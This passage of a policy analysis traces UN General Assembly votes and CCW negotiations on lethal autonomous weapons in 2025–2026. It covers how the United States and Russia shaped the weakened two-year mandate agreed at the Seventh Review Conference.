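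India also voted yes. In its explanation of vote, India (2025) said the CCW was still the appropriate forum and acknowledged the sponsors' efforts to accommodate its concerns.

The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China abstained. Among the countries that sponsored the Draft Articles with the United States, only Poland abstained and none voted against the resolution.

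The argument about the proper forum does not by itself explain the US vote. A government with the same view could vote yes and state its reservations, as India did, or abstain, as Iran did partly because it preferred the GGE.

### Military AI and the new administration

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, between the second and third resolutions. The US delegate did not mention his return when explaining the no vote on autonomous weapons, but the United States explicitly stated the administration's views when explaining another no vote that week.

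The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a resolution on military AI in general, not just weapons that select their own targets. Its main new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, followed by a factual summary. The Dutch delegate said the sponsors were not presuming any particular outcome. The UN Secretariat estimated the extra cost at about $78,000.

In its *Explanation of vote* on the resolution, the United States said the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It warned that the resolution could lead to a global regime with centralized control over the technology and US "warfighters", and that deciding the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty. In the statement as delivered, the United States also denied that human rights law was relevant to the topic. It said it still welcomed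 talks with other countries outside the UN.

These US fears make more sense as a concern about precedent than as a response to a three-day meeting that could make no decisions. In three years, the Assembly's work on autonomous weapons had grown from a report to consultations to a mention of negotiations. The full Assembly adopted the military AI resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in voting no.

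The United States also opposed a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. That vote is weaker evidence of a new US approach, because Britain and France also voted no.

Several other votes at the session suggest that the administration had become more willing to break with other states. The United States voted against the annual resolution on the cluster munitions treaty after years of abstaining, and broke a consensus on environmental norms in arms control. In an *Explanation of vote* (2025) on nuclear weapons, it said its votes that year reflected the administration's priority of making the UN more efficient. Objections to standard UN language on gender or development goals do not seem to have influenced the vote on autonomous weapons. The United States listed 16 texts with such language in a separate *Explanation of vote*, and the autonomous weapons resolution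 was not among them.

The change of administration probably contributed more to the US vote against the 2025 resolution than the change of text did. Washington's closest partners on the issue did not vote against the same text, and Russia said the sponsors were "once again" pushing toward negotiations, which suggests that Russia saw no great change of direction. This is an inference, however. The 2025 text mentioned negotiations, which the 2023 text had not called for, and an earlier administration might have abstained.

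The new administration praised the GGE in Geneva but attacked a three-day UN meeting on military AI in the same city. The most likely reason for the difference is that the United States can block a decision in the GGE but not in the Assembly.

### Less than the campaign wanted

Stop Killer Robots had requested another round of talks in New York and a goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026, but the 2025 resolution included neither. The sponsors instead called on the CCW, which could act only by consensus, to complete the elements of an instrument, as the campaign reported in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

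The sponsors were cautious because a resolution that opened negotiations in the Assembly would have contradicted the 15 states that insisted on the CCW, and might have lost India's support. It could still have passed by a wide margin, but with fewer of the countries that have large armed forces. With the milder text, the United States was one of six states that voted no, along with Russia, North Korea and Israel, and none of the other governments behind the Draft Articles joined them.

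In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked governments to use the next First Committee session to declare that they intended to start negotiations urgently. The committee approved a fourth resolution that autumn with 163 votes in favor, seven more than in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The US vote is unconfirmed, as is what the text added to the 2025 version. Another vote at the session gives little reason to think the United States had softened its position. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that on 29 October the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on the illicit trade in small arms, which the committee had adopted without a vote in each of the previous four years.

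## The 2026 expert text and the Review Conference

The Assembly could call for an agreement on autonomous weapons, but states did the drafting in Geneva. Under the GGE's 2023 mandate, they were to write down what an agreement might contain before deciding whether it would be a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) gives the original target date as "preferably before the end of 2025". The group finished in September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

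The vague mandate let both camps take part. Treaty supporters could treat the elements as a first draft of a protocol. The United States wrote in 2024 that the mandate "clearly orients" the group toward producing an instrument, but a non-binding document would also count as one.

### The rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced the rolling text at the second session of 2024 and kept revising it. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from it. A joint statement published as a working paper (CCW, 2025) calls the text a work in progress but "a sufficient basis" for fulfilling the group's mandate.

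The United States submitted its own paper that year, *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which Reaching Critical Will lists alongside a new version of the Draft Articles. The chair's description of the weapons also moved closer to US wording. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair restored "identify" beside "select and engage" and replaced "user" with "operator". The Draft Articles contain both "identify" and "operator". Some observers feared that "identify" would narrow the definition, presumably because it might then exclude a weapon that attacks targets identified by a separate system.

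Observers had other complaints about this draft, which the chair presented to them in January 2026. It recommended legal reviews, testing and training rather than requiring them. It also let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures. The chair had taken this exception from the cluster munitions treaty but left out that treaty's reporting duties. The draft also lacked some earlier language on predictability, reliability and traceability. Most participating observers still thought the text was a good basis for negotiations.

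### The last day and a half

The final session opened on 31 August 2026. On Thursday 3 September, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had cut the old paragraph 34, which covered manufacturing among other things. Some delegations would not accept "shall" in it because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken duties states already had.

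South Korea, Canada and France said they could accept the new draft as it stood. Switzerland called it the minimum and warned that further deletions could make the whole package fail. The US delegate said that the draft dealt well with prohibitions and regulation and was a robust enough basis for further work, and described the remaining task of stating the law correctly as "really a technical exercise". Russia called the draft a step in the right direction that still needed fine-tuning.

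The next day the talks were in trouble. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cited two diplomatic sources who said the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat said the US position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington had also formally asked at least six countries to back its position on the draft, which one diplomat took as a sign that it was trying to reach consensus.

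The Washington Post later described the closing hours, drawing on documents and three people familiar with the talks, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). For about 15 hours, in a session without cameras or civil society, US and Russian officials repeatedly changed the text. According to InternetUA's summary of the report, *РФ і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

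The public record supports the account of when the reference to reliability was removed, but not of who was responsible. On the Thursday, Armenia welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability. A week later, Brazil, Ireland and Norway regretted that the final text no longer mentioned reliability.

The United States had a legal argument for some cuts. In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard certain terms in the draft as agreed terms of IHL, and the US delegate wanted the text to separate legal rules clearly from the rest. But that would have required only relabeling the sentence on reliability, not deleting it, and the US-backed Draft Articles also require weapons to be reliable. If Washington did push to remove the word, the legal argument is a weak explanation.

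### What the experts agreed

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to another automatic transcript, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch presented the report at a preparatory meeting the following week. States had finally agreed on a description of the weapons, affirmed that IHL applies, required "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law, and listed measures on risk, bias and accountability.

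The word "control" was a concession by the United States, which had long preferred to speak only of judgment. Its delegate now spoke of the necessity of both. The practical effect may be small. Italy's delegate said people could exercise control and judgment "directly or indirectly", so a drone that hunts armored vehicles with nobody watching might still count as under human control and judgment if a commander had set its limits beforehand.

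Much had disappeared from the earlier drafts. Sources name the states responsible for only some of the changes.

| Missing from the adopted text | Who removed it or why |
|---|---|
| Requirement that weapons work predictably and reliably | The United States and Russia, according to the Washington Post as summarized by InternetUA |
| Ethical considerations | The United States and Russia, same report |
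| Human review, before a strike, of targets chosen by AI | The United States and Russia, same report |
| Traceability | No state named |
| Legal review after a weapon is modified | No state named; the United States said the group needed more time on this |
| Human authorization of material changes to a weapon's mission or targets | No state named; Norway said some measures, including this one, were not mature enough in time |
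| Prohibition of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit | No state named |
| The old paragraph 34 | The chair, because of the dispute over "shall" |

Austria said "a few delegations" had introduced important deletions and changes at the last minute, without naming them. Delegates disagreed about whether the report kept the two-tier approach. France and Spain said it did, Brazil said the language on prohibitions had become weaker, and Cuba said the approach was gone. The Red Cross's comment probably explains the disagreement. It said the report has a structure of prohibitions and restrictions but mostly restates general rules of IHL instead of turning them into specific guidance. The Red Cross called this a missed opportunity but "far from a dead end".

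The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue, but it did not recommend negotiations. The Red Cross delegate, anxious to prevent another round of discussion, told the meeting that the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done".

### Rival plans for the next mandate

In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favor of a binding instrument. The count includes countries outside the CCW and exceeds the CCW's entire membership. More than 70 countries had said they were ready to negotiate from the GGE's text. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign's director put the number of opponents at about a dozen. For the Review Conference, The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that around 100 countries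 supported binding rules.

The most ambitious plan came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold writes a newsletter for Lex International, an advocacy group.

On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, proposed a slower version. It called for 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Britain, France and Germany preferred to negotiate an instrument and leave its legal status open, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said in The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous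 weapons* (2026).

The United States had told the September meeting that future work would need "almost certainly a multi-year mandate with more annual sessions". It also suggested subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. Panama, by contrast, held that the parties should meet for no more than five days if they would not negotiate.

### The US paper of 4 November

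In its own working paper, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.2, the United States proposed that the expert group work for five more years on a non-binding instrument. This would have extended the talks to about the next Review Conference.

Washington argued that states could adopt non-binding rules faster and update them as technology and military practice changed. Such a document would save time at the last step because states would not have to ratify it. But the paper allowed five years for writing it, while Peru allowed two for a draft treaty and the group of seven only one. Norway had already suggested that negotiators aim for a binding instrument and also develop practical guidelines, which states could presumably update more easily.

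The paper also warned that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. The CCW's existing protocols already do this. Austria argued that the lack of common rules was causing fragmentation, with "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Singapore partly supported the United States, saying a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building the weapons stayed out. This is a strong practical objection, but the United States is one of those states and could partly answer it by joining.

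Finally, Washington argued that nobody had shown that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious, or that they need new prohibitions. It said state practice showed that "appropriate use of autonomous functions" could reduce the risk to civilians. Most critics don't need to prove that every autonomous weapon is unlawful. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, for example, wanted bans on weapons that target people and on those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The US argument works well against a total ban, but it doesn't address inappropriate use, and it lets each army decide what counts as appropriate.

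### Five days in Geneva

When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A senior Western diplomat had predicted that Russia would try to stop the European Union, an observer, from speaking. The United States defended observers' right to speak, so the two main opponents of a treaty did not act together on everything. Reuters reported that Russia's objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings.

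Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of the drafting. A clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But by Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".

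On Friday the chair displayed the term "framework protocol" on screen, which few delegates seemed to understand. Treaty supporters then made concessions overnight. They first accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, then agreed to drop that presumption.

At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the proposal no longer promised a treaty, but was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

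### What Washington got

The parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument by consensus and left its legal status open. They scheduled sessions for March and August–September 2027.

| Issue | US position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | The CCW | The CCW |
| Decisions | Consensus | Consensus |
| Length | Five years | Two years |
| Legal status | Non-binding | Left open |
| New prohibitions | No proven need | No reference to prohibitions or restrictions |
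| Meetings | More sessions each year | Two sessions in 2027, the same number as in 2026 |

The United States did not get the long timetable or a commitment to a non-binding result, but this does little to weaken its position. It can still block the adoption of any draft treaty the group produces by 2028, and no treaty follows automatically if the group misses that deadline. However, the shorter mandate gives treaty supporters an earlier opportunity to argue that the CCW has failed.

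### How much was Russia's doing?

Most news reports mainly blame Russia. Reuters wrote that Russian opposition had weakened the outcome, and Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) says Russia blocked formal negotiations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) says The Guardian reported that the talks on a treaty mandate collapsed after Russian objections. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says activists accused both countries of blocking stronger language but complained of obstruction "largely by Russia".

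These accounts are consistent if the two main concessions came at different times. In Løvold's version, treaty supporters gave up a guaranteed protocol late on Friday to win over both Russia and the United States, which had argued in writing against a binding result. They dropped "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" only after 2 a.m., and he reports only Russia objecting to those words at that stage. Russia therefore seems mainly responsible for the final weakening, while the United States shares responsibility for the loss of a treaty mandate, which was more important.

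It is unknown whether Washington would have blocked a protocol on its own, because Russia's refusal meant that Washington never had to choose. The evidence is also thin, since the talks took place in private and Løvold works for a group that criticized the result.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, called the deal a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. He also said the coming work would clarify which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate, according to *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. The agreed mandate does not require the group to do either.

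Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" and said the delay put civilians at risk. Coyle, speaking for Human Rights Watch, told reporters that the conference had failed to produce the urgent action needed because the technology was developing rapidly. The conference did not launch the negotiations on a new protocol that the Red Cross had asked for in September. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Some observers and former military officers said states should now be ready to consider a process outside the CCW.
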